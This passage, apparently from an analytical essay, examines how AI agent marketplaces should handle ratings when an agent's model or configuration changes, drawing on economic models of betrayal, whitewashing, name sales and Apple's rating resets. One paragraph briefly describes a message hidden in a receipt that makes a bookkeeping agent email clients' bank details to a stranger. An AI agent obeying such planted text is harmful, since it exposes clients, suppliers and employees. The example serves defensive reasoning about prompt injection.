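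| Jobs in the average | New jobs until it reaches 90% | Chance that a steady 98% agent shows less than 90% | Chance that a steady 95% agent shows less than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 3 | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| Last 20 | 6 | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Last 50 | 15 | 0.05% | 3.8% |
| Last 100 | 29 | Under 0.01% | 1.1% |
| All 200 and any new ones | 80 | Under 0.01% | 0.1% |

An agent that does one job a day completes about seven separate 50-job windows a year, so a steady 95% agent has roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm in that time. The chance is higher if the marketplace checks after every job.

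Some real shops have decided that giving recent reviews more weight is worth the noise. *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026) announced in August that the store, which distributes add-ons for Google's browser, will base its ratings more on recent reviews.

These calculations assume that customers notice bad work at once. If every rating arrives two months late, which is plausible in bookkeeping, the agent does 60 jobs before anyone rates the first one. The lifetime average then takes 140 jobs to fall to 90%, and the 50-job average takes 75. The 50-job window still helps, but about 22 customers get bad work before its average falls that far.

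### When betrayal pays

An operator can exploit the delay, but doing so may cost more in lost business than it brings in. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. The paper treats the agent as the one who decides, but "the operator" fits better here because the money goes to whoever controls the agent.

In their model, reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The level *F* is how good the ratings are. The maturity *M* is how much evidence supports them, with recent evidence counting for more. Together they determine *v*, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent each period. In the numerical examples, *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*, so it can't exceed 1. An agent with excellent ratings but almost no history attracts little business.

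In each period the operator either works honestly or betrays its customers. If it works honestly, it earns a fee *f* on each unit of *v* and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves later ratings. If it betrays them, it keeps a share θ of everything they have entrusted to it. For example, the operator of a bookkeeping agent with access to a client's bank account could divert a payment. After a betrayal, the operator pays a cost *r* to restart and continues from a worse position, under either a new ID or the old one with damaged ratings.

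Betrayal pays if

θ*v* − *r* + β*V*(after betrayal) > *fv* − *c* + β*V*(after honest work)

*c* is the spending on quality, and *V* is the value of all future earnings from a given position. β, between 0 and 1, is what one unit of money in the next period is worth to the operator today. The operator betrays when what it can take now, minus the cost of starting again, plus what it can still earn afterwards, exceeds what it would earn by staying honest.

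The condition becomes simple if ratings move so slowly that one period hardly changes them. Spending on quality then has no effect worth paying for, and an honest operator earns *fv* in every period, which is worth *fv*/(1 − β) today. If a fresh start brings only a small volume *v*₀, with too little to steal to be worth another restart, betrayal pays when

θ*v* − *r* + β*fv*₀/(1 − β) > *fv*/(1 − β)

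Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, *r* = 0.05 and *v*₀ = 0.01 as their standard example. These are illustrative values, not measurements from a market. With β = 0.9, the condition is

0.7*v* − 0.0446 > 0.6*v*

so betrayal pays once *v* exceeds 0.446. An agent with a rating level of 0.98 gets there when its maturity passes about 0.2. A newcomer with the same ratings would stay honest because it has too little business to be worth stealing. With β = 0.95, future fees are worth twice as much and the right-hand side becomes 1.2*v*, so betrayal never pays.

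In this model, a better reputation always makes the operator's position more valuable, but it can also make betrayal more tempting because customers entrust more to the agent. When ratings move slowly and there is no stake, temptation increases with reputation if θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β). Here θ is what the operator can take once from a unit of business, and *f*/(1 − β) is the total fees it could earn from that unit by staying. In the example, θ is 0.7, so the condition holds when *f*/(1 − β) is 0.6 but not when it is 1.2. This condition closely matches the full numerical solution when new results have 0.1% of the weight in the rating, and it becomes less accurate as that share grows.

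Gatta and colleagues prove that letting an operator keep more of its reputation after a betrayal never makes betrayal less attractive, as long as future earnings depend on reputation in the same way. In their numerical solutions, forcing the operator to start again generally leaves fewer situations in which betrayal is profitable.

A marketplace can also require a stake, a deposit that the operator loses if it betrays a customer. Suppose the stake is 10% of the business the agent handles, and locking up the money costs the operator 3% of the deposit each period. With β = 0.9, betrayal is then profitable only if *v* exceeds about 1.5, which is impossible. A stake of about 8% would also be enough. But an operator who cared nothing about future business might need to stake about 61%, because only the deposit would keep it honest.

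A larger stake also makes honest work less profitable, so honest operators spend no more on quality and may spend less. If the stake is expensive to lock up, increasing it can even make betrayal relatively more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. Under the model's assumptions, and when ratings change slowly, this is never enough to make an honest operator betray.

### Changing the model to cover a silent swap

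Gatta and colleagues model an operator who abandons an identity or damages it. Swapping the agent's configuration can leave its identity looking undamaged, so the calculation needs some changes.

The model doesn't cover a swap before an unusually large job, because volume in it depends only on reputation. Suppose the operator with β = 0.95, no stake and a usual volume of 0.5, who never finds betrayal worthwhile in the model, is offered a job *J* times the usual size. Betrayal is then worth 0.35*J* − 0.039 and honest work is worth 0.03*J* + 0.57, so betrayal is worth more once *J* exceeds about 1.9. This operator would cheat a client whose job was twice the usual size. A 10% stake raises the limit only to about 2.1. A long record of small jobs is therefore weak protection for a customer with a very large one.

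Quietly switching to a cheaper AI model is closer to the choice of quality in Gatta and colleagues' model than to the one-time betrayal. They find that operators who always stay honest tend to spend less on quality as their rating rises and more as maturity increases. An operator with excellent ratings gains little by improving them. But each new result has a fixed weight in their model's rating, whereas in a lifetime average each result counts for less as the record grows. The switch also saves money on each job, and the operator has no restart cost until customers leave.

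Suppose that the operator earns a profit *h* on each job and the cheaper model saves it a further *g*. Customers notice nothing for *D* jobs and then all leave for good. If β now applies to each job, the switch pays when

*g*(1 − β^*D*) > *h*β^*D*

The left side is the savings before customers leave, and the right side is the profits lost afterwards. The table uses a profit of $10, a saving of $4 and β = 0.99, and assumes that customers leave when the average reaches 90%.

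| Record and average shown | Jobs before customers leave | Savings, in today's money | Lost profit, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ratings, lifetime average | 80 | $221 | $448 |
| 400 ratings, lifetime average | 160 | $320 | $200 |
| Any length, last 50 jobs | 15 | $56 | $860 |

With these numbers, cheating becomes profitable once the record passes about 312 ratings. A longer record makes customers more confident and gives the operator more time before they discover the cheating. The 50-job average removes this advantage.

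Real customers don't all leave at the same moment, and a careful operator could avoid losing any. If it sends two jobs in seven to the cheaper model and the rest to the good one, its average settles at 90% (5/7 × 98% + 2/7 × 70%). A 50-job average would fluctuate around the same figure. Customers whose work goes to the cheaper model have a 30% chance of a bad job and can't see that risk in the score.

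### Who buys a good name

An operator can also profit from its reputation by selling it. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes hands. Tadelis shows that people will then always trade names, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names, because someone could always do better by acting differently.

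*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better sellers still can't set themselves apart by which names they buy. Roughly, this is because if only good bookkeepers bought names with a 98% record, customers would pay full price to anyone who had one. Bad bookkeepers would then want those names too, since they could charge their first customers the same price. A high price for an agent ID is therefore poor evidence that its new owner will do good work.

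The prospect of selling a good name may not keep operators honest until they retire. Filipovich (2000) studied several theoretical economies where buyers had imperfect information, and found that trade in names didn't improve the quality of what people bought and sometimes made matters worse.

The results are more encouraging when customers can see the sale. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) shows that customers may keep trusting a name they know has been sold, and that competent firms can then distinguish themselves. The paper shows only that this can happen, but that is still a good reason for marketplaces to announce sales. A seller can hand over an account password without customers knowing, which is the situation Tadelis describes, whereas an ERC-8004 transfer is at least visible in the log.

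### What happened to The Great Suspender

Browser add-ons are a real example, because they can get a new owner and then update themselves. The Great Suspender, a Chrome add-on that put unused tabs to sleep, had about two million users. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) describes how its creator passed it to a new owner in June 2020. The public announcement mentioned a purchase but didn't identify the buyer.

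Few users noticed any change until October, when the new owner released an update through which an outside party could read and alter what people sent through their browsers. Investigators never established exactly how that party used this access. The add-on kept its name and its page in the store, and most active users received the update automatically, according to CNCF's *The Great Suspender*, an incident record from an open-source software foundation. A few people warned about the update that month, but Google didn't remove the add-on until 4 February 2021. By then the new owner had released a version without the harmful code, but most existing installations kept the harmful version.

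The buyer had acquired two million installations that somebody else had earned, and kept most of them for eight months. The Hacker News (2026) reports a more recent case in which an add-on called QuickLens got a new owner on 1 February 2026 and a harmful update only 16 days later. The update kept the original functions, so a user who judged the add-on by whether it worked would have found nothing wrong.

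Recent ratings are much less useful against this sort of change than against bad bookkeeping. A new owner could keep the bookkeeping agent's entries accurate while secretly copying its clients' bank details. The ratings would all be good, whether the marketplace counted the last 50 jobs or all of them. Ratings do respond when users notice a change. In Digital Inspiration's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision*, a seller describes ratings falling after the new owners added hidden advertising.

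These cases show that a buyer can want a trusted name for reasons unrelated to the product. They aren't evidence of how often a sale causes harm, since they attracted attention because something went wrong.

### When a valuable name keeps an operator honest

Most operators probably won't do any of this, because they expect to be in business next year. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's study of eBay, sellers' sales stopped growing after a single negative rating, and an operator who has built a reputation over 200 jobs has a lot to lose.

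Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* explains a difficulty that the economist Bengt Holmström raised with this argument. Once customers are convinced that a firm is good, they blame a bad result on bad luck. The firm can then cut corners without losing much business, so a secure reputation weakens the incentive to do the good work that earned it. The Beta score has the same problem, since another bad job lowers the bookkeeping agent's score only from 0.975 to 0.970.

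Holmström's argument concerns a firm without competitors. Hörner shows that competition can restore the incentive, because a customer will leave even a good firm if she thinks a rival is better. If ten other bookkeeping agents have a score of 0.975, that small drop could put this one at the bottom of the list. Of the several possible outcomes in his model, Hörner concentrates on one in which customers leave after a single bad result. This keeps good firms working hard, but it also drives out the unlucky ones.

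*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) identifies four things that determine how well reputation works: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how quickly they learn from results, how much the seller values future business, and how much demand responds to reputation. For the bookkeeping agent, the argument is convincing if clients discover errors within weeks and can easily switch to a competitor, and if the operator's future profits are worth more than it could take from any one client. It is much weaker if the operator plans to sell the ID, can easily return under a new one, or has just won a job far larger than usual.

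Even then, a valuable reputation only gives the operator a reason to test the new model carefully and to switch back if it does worse. The test might still not include the kind of receipt that the new model gets wrong.

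## Work out what a reset would cost

A marketplace that doesn't want to rely on the operator's tests could erase an agent's track record at every change. The bookkeeping agent would keep its name, but its page would show no ratings until customers had rated the new model's work. Nobody could then mistake the old model's 196 good jobs for the new model's. But the agent's Beta score would immediately fall from 0.975 to 0.5, even if the new model was just as good.

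### Who pays

A reset most obviously hurts the operator, because its agent now looks as if nobody has ever hired it. The operator has to cut its price or wait for business, and do so again after the next update.

A reset takes away information that customers could have used. Suppose a marketplace lists ten recently updated agents with long records and ten newcomers. Nine of the veterans still do 98% of jobs well, and one has dropped to 50%. Five of the newcomers do 98% of jobs well, and the other five do 50%. A customer who can see which agents are veterans and picks one of them at random has about a 7% chance of a bad job. If a reset makes all twenty look alike, a customer who picks at random has about a 16% chance.

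Good newcomers benefit at first because they no longer compete with long records. But customers can't tell them from operators whose bad ratings have just disappeared, and the newcomers will lose their own ratings at their next update.

If every edit erases an agent's ratings, its operator will also make fewer edits, including urgent ones. Suppose someone discovers that a message hidden in a receipt can make the bookkeeping agent email a client's bank details to a stranger, and that one new line in the instructions would prevent it. Adding the line now would erase 200 ratings, so the operator is tempted to wait until it next changes the model and have one reset instead of two. Until then, its clients are exposed, and so are the suppliers and employees whose details are in their accounts.

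The rule also gives operators a reason to hide updates, because they lose their ratings if they report one, and the marketplace usually has to take their word for what is running.

### How long a new record takes

With the Beta score's starting assumption that every success rate is equally likely, the chance that the true rate exceeds *x* after *n* good jobs and no bad ones is

1 − *x*^(*n* + 1)

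To be 95% sure that the rate exceeds 90%, a customer needs 0.9^(*n* + 1) to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least 28. For a rate above 99%, the customer needs 0.99^(*n* + 1) to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least 298.

| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Good jobs in a row | At 5 jobs a week | At 500 jobs a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 28 | Nearly 6 weeks | Under half a day |
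| Above 95% | 58 | Nearly 12 weeks | Under a day |
| Above 99% | 298 | About 60 weeks | About 4 days |

These are the best cases, because they assume that the agent never fails and every customer leaves a rating. With one failure, the agent would need 45 jobs instead of 28, or 472 instead of 298. An agent that does 98% of its jobs well has only a 57% chance of completing 28 without a failure. Many customers also don't leave ratings. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) cites an earlier finding that only half of eBay's buyers did. At that rate, all the times in the table would double.

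The leading AI model has recently changed about every seven weeks. If an operator switched each time, an agent doing 5 jobs a week would complete 35 jobs on each model. Even if every job went well and every customer left a rating, the agent could show a success rate above 90% only in the last ten days before each reset. Even with just one switch a year, it would do only 260 jobs between resets, too few to show 99%. The agent with 500 jobs a week could show 99% by the end of its first week.

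Resets are therefore much harder on small operators than on large ones, though the difference is smaller when mistakes take time to surface. If clients need two months to notice a wrong entry, a busy agent will have thousands of ratings by then, but they will all be weak evidence of its accuracy.

The result is even worse if edits to instructions and tools also count as changes. An agent that does about 11 jobs per version can show with 95% confidence only that its success rate exceeds 78%.

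### Why a new name has to cost something

Operators can also erase a record without the marketplace's help, by dropping an ID with bad ratings and registering a new one. This is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how whitewashing affects a market where new names are free.

In the model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each period. If both players in a pair cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each period, a share α of the players leaves permanently and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

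If players can't change names, nearly everyone stays honest under a simple rule, which is to cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, so cheating is worthwhile only if the player is likely to have left by then.

This rule fails when new names are free, because a cheat can collect the extra 1, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats. That works in theory, but if one player cheated by accident, cooperation would end for everyone, and in a large market such accidents happen in almost every period.

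What does work is to treat newcomers badly. Under the rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", a veteran who meets a newcomer sometimes cheats, and the newcomer has to cooperate anyway. After one period, the newcomer becomes a veteran. A player who cheats and takes a new name has to pay these dues again. If *q* is the share of periods in which newcomers pay, and mistakes are rare, cheating doesn't pay as long as

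(1 − α) × *q* × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1

The right side is the gain from cheating. On the left, 1 − α is the chance that the player is still around to suffer for it. The part in square brackets is the average loss from being a newcomer. Meeting a veteran costs 2, because the player loses 1 instead of gaining 1. Meeting another newcomer costs 1, because the player gives up the chance to exploit that newcomer. The smallest *q* that satisfies the condition is

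*q* = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

If a tenth of the players leave each period, newcomers have to pay dues about 58% of the time. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1, so the pair is worse off by 1. The average payoff falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α)

or about 0.95. The market loses roughly 5% of the value of full cooperation, and true newcomers bear most of the loss although they have done nothing wrong.

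Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better when the population is large and mistakes occasionally happen. Newcomers must do enough worse than veterans, on average, that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. The most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans, which makes newcomers worse off and veterans better off. Giving newcomers only small jobs until they have proved themselves is less efficient, because nobody gets the value of the larger jobs. The players could treat newcomers more leniently after a period without cheating, but such periods are rare in a large market.

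The dues themselves make a new identity costly, and in the example 95% of the benefit of cooperation remains even though names are free. Hu and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic when they cite this result as proof that reputation formally requires costly identities, which AI agents don't have.

### One name per person

An entry fee would replace the dues with an explicit charge, but it's hard to set one that suits everybody. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters to the rich players only a hundredth as much as it does to the rest. If a tenth of players leave each period, the fee has to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and paying to re-enter, but a poor player's whole expected time in the game is worth only 10. Agent operators range from students to multinationals, so a marketplace that charged for IDs would have a similar problem.

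Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once in a given market. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the new identifier without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. The intermediary knows that the person has an identifier but not which one. Other players can then refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't have such an identifier, and newcomers who have one no longer need to pay dues.

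For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, since anyone can create another agent. The method depends on how well the marketplace can check who is applying. A passport can identify a person, but a company could apply again through a subsidiary, so the marketplace would also need to know who owns each company.

A rule that erases the record at every update would undo this remedy. Even an operator limited to one identifier for life could clear its ratings by changing a comma in the agent's instructions. In one way this is better for a bad operator than whitewashing, because it keeps the name that old customers recognise.

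Leyden (2021), in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, points out that whether an operator with complaints would want a reset depends on how customers regard a product with no ratings. If they expect an unrated bookkeeping agent to do 90% of its jobs well, an operator whose record shows 80% gains from a reset, and one whose record shows 98% loses. The rule then encourages updates from operators whose agents do bad work and discourages them from everyone else.

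Resets also give an operator little reason to worry about bad ratings on its last jobs before the reset. Model providers announce retirement dates, so the operator may know two months ahead when its record will disappear. If clients take two months to notice errors and the operator changes models every seven weeks, every complaint arrives after a reset has erased the record it would have affected.

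Apple's App Store provides evidence that resets help sellers with bad records. For nearly a decade, the store cleared an app's displayed rating whenever its developer released an update. *The Fate of the App* (Gutt, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) examines updates that developers had to make because Apple had released a new operating system. Demand rose sharply for apps with poor ratings and fell sharply for apps with good ones, and the effect on the good apps lasted longer. A provider that retires a model forces an agent's operator to make a change, much as Apple forced developers to update. Gutt and colleagues didn't find this asymmetry between good and bad apps when developers updated by choice, so the evidence is weaker for voluntary changes.

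### What newcomers lose

The value of a good record is hard to measure because sellers with good records usually differ from newcomers in other ways too. To control for those differences, Resnick and colleagues worked with an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and, choosing at random, sold one lot from each pair under his own name and the other under a new one. He packed and shipped both in the same way. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his own name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

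This comes close to testing what a reset costs a seller who hasn't changed. The same percentage of a $500 bookkeeping job would be about $40, but the loss could easily be larger, since a bad bookkeeper can do more damage than a bad postcard dealer.

In a smaller experiment, one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay the dealer's new identities. A new seller with a couple of complaints would therefore have gained little by starting again. But earlier studies of eBay disagree about how much ratings matter. Resnick and colleagues list 15, including one from 2002 in which golf club sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned about $46 more per sale than newcomers, on an average price of $409. Three of the 15 found no benefit from positive ratings.

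Newcomers can also fail to get any work. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) hired 952 workers for ten hours of data entry on oDesk, an online marketplace, and gave them public evaluations. She chose them at random from 3,767 applicants who had asked for $3 an hour or less. Being hired once substantially improved their later chances of employment, and a detailed evaluation helped more than a brief one.

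Pallais argues that the employer who tries out an unknown worker takes the risk while every later employer benefits from the evaluation, so too few employers are willing to go first. The bookkeeping agent would have the same problem after each reset, when some client has to be the first to trust the new model with her accounts. But its operator can compensate her by charging little or nothing for the first jobs, which is hard for a worker earning $3 an hour.

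### What happened when Apple stopped resetting ratings

Developers disliked Apple's reset policy. One wrote in 2014 that he feared the first two or three reviewers would dislike his new version and nobody would find it afterwards. Apple's head of marketing, Philip Schiller, described developers' choice as "fix some bugs and blow away my ratings or keep my high rating." From 19 September 2017, Apple let developers decide at each update whether to keep the old rating.

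Leyden compared the year before that date with the year after. In the version of the study published in 2025, Leyden found that updates became about 35% more frequent once the resets ended, from roughly one every seven weeks to one every five and a half. The change was immediate and lasted. The increase was largest for highly rated apps, as one would expect if their developers had been protecting their ratings.

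The change came with a new version of Apple's operating system, which could have affected updates in other ways. Leyden's working paper compares apps with different ratings in the same category and week, so anything that affected them all equally can't explain the result. Apps outside the top quarter by downloads, which probably depended more on their ratings, also responded more strongly than those in it. Apps that were slow to collect new ratings may have responded more too, but that difference was small and disappeared when Leyden left out the summer before the change.

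Developers had held back both new features and bug fixes. The working paper's analysis of release notes was inconclusive about whether they dropped the fixes or saved them for a larger release. Leyden didn't look at security fixes separately, but even delaying one can do harm if an attacker already knows about the flaw.

Customers also lost information. In the year before the change, 30.3% of the weekly observations in Leyden's sample were of apps labeled "No Ratings", which Apple displayed until five people had rated the current version. The share fell to 6.7% in the year after. App quality, as measured by average ratings, also rose.

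Apple's compromise, an optional reset, would work less well for AI agents if customers couldn't see when an operator had used it. Operators with bad records would clear their ratings while those with good records kept theirs, so the marketplace could no longer use ratings to punish anyone. If an agent's page says that its operator chose to clear 200 ratings, customers can take that into account.

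### When a reset is worth the cost

The main advantage of a reset is that everybody can understand it. The marketplace doesn't have to judge how much an agent has changed, and an operator can't argue that its new model is really the old one with improvements. All the ratings shown are for the version that will do the work. Apple's policy also gave developers a reason to make each version good and gave those who had started badly another chance.

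Resets are also safer than averages. Suppose an agent pays a firm's staff each month. Each run saves the firm $50, and a serious failure costs it $200,000, so the agent is worth using only if it fails less than once in 4,000 runs. It has completed 12,000 runs without a failure, which is just about enough to show this with 95% confidence. The operator then replaces the model. If the new one fails once in 1,000 runs, the firm loses an average of $200 on each run to save $50. The old record can't rule that out, so the firm should treat the agent as unproven until it has other evidence. In the meantime it gives up $50 on each run, which is less than it could lose by using the agent.

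Suppose the bookkeeping agent's operator corrects a spelling mistake in its instructions. If the agent does one job a day, a customer would need at least four weeks after a reset to be 95% sure that its success rate exceeds 90%, and nearly ten months to be equally sure that it exceeds 99%. The reset would protect her only against the small chance that the correction affected the agent's work. The operator would sensibly leave the mistake in place. The marketplace could exempt harmless edits, but then somebody would have to judge which edits are harmless, and the rule would no longer be simple.

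A full replacement of the model is a better reason for a reset, since nobody can read the new weights to see what has changed. But resetting the score from 0.975 to 0.5 brings it closer to the new model's success rate only if that rate is below about 74%. A fall that large would far exceed the differences in policy compliance that Kang and colleagues found between models, though a bad choice of model could do more damage to bookkeeping. Still, most operators who replace a model that does 98% of its jobs well will try to avoid one that fails a quarter of the time, so keeping some of the old record will usually give the customer a better forecast than keeping none.

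## Set a rule for how much of the old record counts

A marketplace that keeps part of an agent's record has to decide how large a part. It should settle this before any update arrives, because afterwards each operator will argue for the answer that flatters its agent. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. The operator reports every change and says which parts of the configuration it touched. An urgent security fix can go live first, with the report following the same day. If someone discovers a change that the operator hid, the old ratings stop counting.
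2. The marketplace sorts the change by what it could affect. A new bank feed can spoil the reconciliation but not the choice of accounts, while a new model can affect everything.
3. The operator or an auditor runs the old and new versions on the same test jobs.
4. The marketplace sets a carry-over weight, *w*, which is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much of the old track record counts.
5. The marketplace limits the jobs that the agent can take at first.
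6. New ratings count in full, so they gradually outweigh the old ones.

### The discounted score

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they run a trial that resembles an earlier one. They can learn something about the new treatment from the earlier patients, but less than they would from the same number of new patients. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a way to give the earlier data partial weight.

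Suppose the old version of an agent had a fixed probability *p* of doing a job well. The chance of a particular sequence of *g* good and *b* bad jobs is then

*p*^*g* × (1 − *p*)^*b*

Ibrahim and Chen raise this expression to a power between 0 and 1. With *w* as the power, it becomes

*p*^(*wg*) × (1 − *p*)^(*wb*)

This is what a shorter record, with *wg* good jobs and *wb* bad ones, would have given. So the marketplace can multiply the old successes and failures by *w*, add the new ones, and calculate the Beta score as usual. If the new version has done *g*′ good jobs and *b*′ bad ones,

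score = (*wg* + *g*′ + 1) / (*w*(*g* + *b*) + *g*′ + *b*′ + 2)

A weight of 1 pools the two records, and a weight of 0 is a full reset. Suppose the bookkeeping agent does 20 jobs with its new model and fails 6 of them. With *w* = 0.1, the old record counts as 19.6 good jobs and 0.4 bad ones, and the score is

(19.6 + 14 + 1) / (20 + 20 + 2) = 34.6/42, or about 0.82

| Weight | Old jobs counted | Score before any new job | After 20 new jobs, 6 failed | After 20 new jobs, none failed |
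|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The choice of weight matters a great deal if the new model is bad, though any weight above zero works about equally well if the model is good. At *w* = 0.1, the agent starts with nearly all of its old score, but after 20 jobs customers can see that something has gone wrong.

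Discounting all 200 ratings is better than keeping only the last 20, unless the old version was itself changing. Both methods leave 20 old jobs, but the last 20 might by chance include none of the four failures or three of them, while discounting always leaves 0.4 of a failure.

Ibrahim and Chen warn against relying on a single weight. In one example, they analyze an AIDS trial of 183 patients using data from an earlier trial of 823. The 95% interval for the drug's effect excluded zero only under the heaviest weight they tried, when the earlier trial counted for roughly half. A marketplace could follow their advice by showing an agent's score under two or three weights, at least to customers with large jobs.

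### How to choose the weight

The best weight depends on how far the new success rate is from the old one. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for it. His aim is to predict new results as well as possible, with a heavy penalty for confident forecasts that turn out wrong. For jobs that either succeed or fail, the formula is

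*w* = 1 / (1 + 2*ND*)

*N* is the number of old ratings. *D* measures the gap between the old success rate *p* and the new one *q*:

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If the rates are equal, *D* is 0 and the whole record counts. The table shows the formula's results for an agent whose old success rate was 98%.

| New success rate | Weight for 200 old ratings | Old jobs counted | Weight for 2,000 old ratings | Old jobs counted |
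|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 97% | 0.56 | 113 | 0.11 | 228 |
| 95% | 0.17 | 34 | 0.02 | 40 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 9 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 2 | 0.001 | 2 |

If the new model is any worse, a longer record should get a smaller weight. A record of any length is worth at most 1/(2*D*) jobs, which is about 41 when the success rate falls from 98% to 95%. If a marketplace gave every updated agent's old record a weight of 0.1, it would count 200 old jobs for an agent with 2,000 ratings, far too many if the agent's success rate had dropped to 95%. The marketplace would do better to set a maximum number of old jobs as well as a weight.

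Nobody knows the new success rate, so the customer has to estimate it. If she knew it, she wouldn't need the old ratings. A rough estimate is enough, since Reznik finds that using double the best weight makes the forecasts only slightly worse. But his numerical checks used success rates between 20% and 50%, so the formula may be less accurate for an agent that rarely fails.

The before-and-after test can supply the estimate. In the earlier example with 1,060 receipts, accuracy fell from 95% to 92%, which gives a weight of about 0.26 for 200 old ratings. But the two ends of the 95% interval for that fall give weights of 0.77 and 0.13, and a cautious marketplace would use the lower weight. Reznik doesn't suggest this, but it usefully requires operators to test more if they want to keep more of their record, because more receipts narrow the interval. If both versions are exactly 95% accurate,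 the lower weight is 0.10 with 100 test receipts for each version, 0.46 with 1,060, and 0.87 with 10,000. An operator who tests ten receipts and finds "no difference" keeps almost none of its old record.

A weight makes the old record count for less, but it doesn't lower the success rate in that record. So if the test shows a fall of three points, the marketplace should print that next to the score.

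Another approach is to learn the weight from the new ratings as they arrive. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) describes one version, in which the weight depends on how well the old and new data agree. Another version starts with a range of possible weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) reports that this version keeps discounting the old data even when the new data match them perfectly.

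*From priors to performance* (2026), an overview of such methods, also covers a mixture, which may suit a marketplace better. In a simple version, the marketplace starts with a 50% chance that the whole old record applies and a 50% chance that it is irrelevant to the new model, then updates those chances after each job. The bookkeeping agent would start at about 0.74. After 20 good jobs, the chance that the old record applies would rise to 93%, and the score to 0.98. After 20 jobs with 6 failures, that chance would fall below 0.1%, and the score would be 0.68, the same as after a reset. Such a sharp drop is sensible because an agent that still did 98% of its jobs well would fail 6 or more in only about two of every million sets of 20 jobs. The mixture is harder to explain to customers than a fixed weight, and the 50% is as much a guess as any value of *w*.

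Reznik doesn't test his formula on AI agents, and none of the agent designs discussed below includes a test of a carry-over weight. A marketplace with records of a few hundred past updates could run its own test by trying several weights on each update and seeing which would have best predicted the next 50 ratings. Until somebody does that, a weight such as 0.1 is a judgement. With 200 old ratings, Reznik's formula gives about 0.1 if the success rate has fallen from 98% to between 93% and 94%. That is a fairly pessimistic guess if the operator is careful, but an optimistic one if not.

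### Should old failures count in full?

Discounting helps operators with bad records as well as good ones. Suppose an agent has done only 140 of its 200 jobs well. Weighting those jobs at 0.1 barely changes its score, from 0.70 to 0.68. But after 20 good jobs with the new model, its score would be 0.83, instead of 0.73 without the discount. An operator might make a pointless change just to make the agent's past failures count less.

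To prevent this, a marketplace could discount the successes and keep every failure at full weight. Before any new job, the bookkeeping agent's score would then be

(19.6 + 1) / (19.6 + 4 + 2) = 20.6/25.6, or about 0.80

instead of 0.94. Nobody could shed a failure by changing models. There is also a decent argument that a failure says more than a success about an agent's operator, who chose to put that version on sale.

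But the resulting number is no longer a forecast. The agent with 140 good jobs would fall to 0.20, although it did 70% of its work well and nobody has shown that the new model is worse. The rule is also hard on operators who fix faults. Even if the bookkeeping agent's new model never fails, the agent needs 75 good jobs to get back to 0.95, compared with 6 when the marketplace discounts both kinds of rating.

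Repeated updates make this worse. Suppose the agent always does 98% of its jobs well, changes models every seven weeks and completes 35 jobs on each one. Every update cuts its counted successes to a tenth, while its failures accumulate. After 20 updates, or a little under three years, it would have about 38 discounted successes, 18 failures and a score of 0.67. An operator could avoid this by never updating, which Apple's resets encouraged.

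So the forecast should discount successes and failures equally. The marketplace can use other methods to keep operators from escaping a bad record. It can list the old failures in full on the operator's own record, where they remain after a change of model. It can refuse to let a change raise a score by itself, so that an agent with a score of 0.30 stays there until customers rate the new version. It can also keep a serious failure at full weight until the operator shows that the new version handles similar cases. If two of the bookkeeper's four bad jobs came from receipts in foreign currencies, the marketplace could reasonably require a good result on a few hundred such receipts before discounting those two failures.

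### The first jobs after a change

Even with a sensible weight, the score is weak evidence of how well the new model performs until it has done some work. The marketplace can reduce customers' potential losses until then. For the first 20 jobs, it might bar the bookkeeping agent from jobs larger than usual and pay an accountant to check the entries, since clients can be slow to notice errors.

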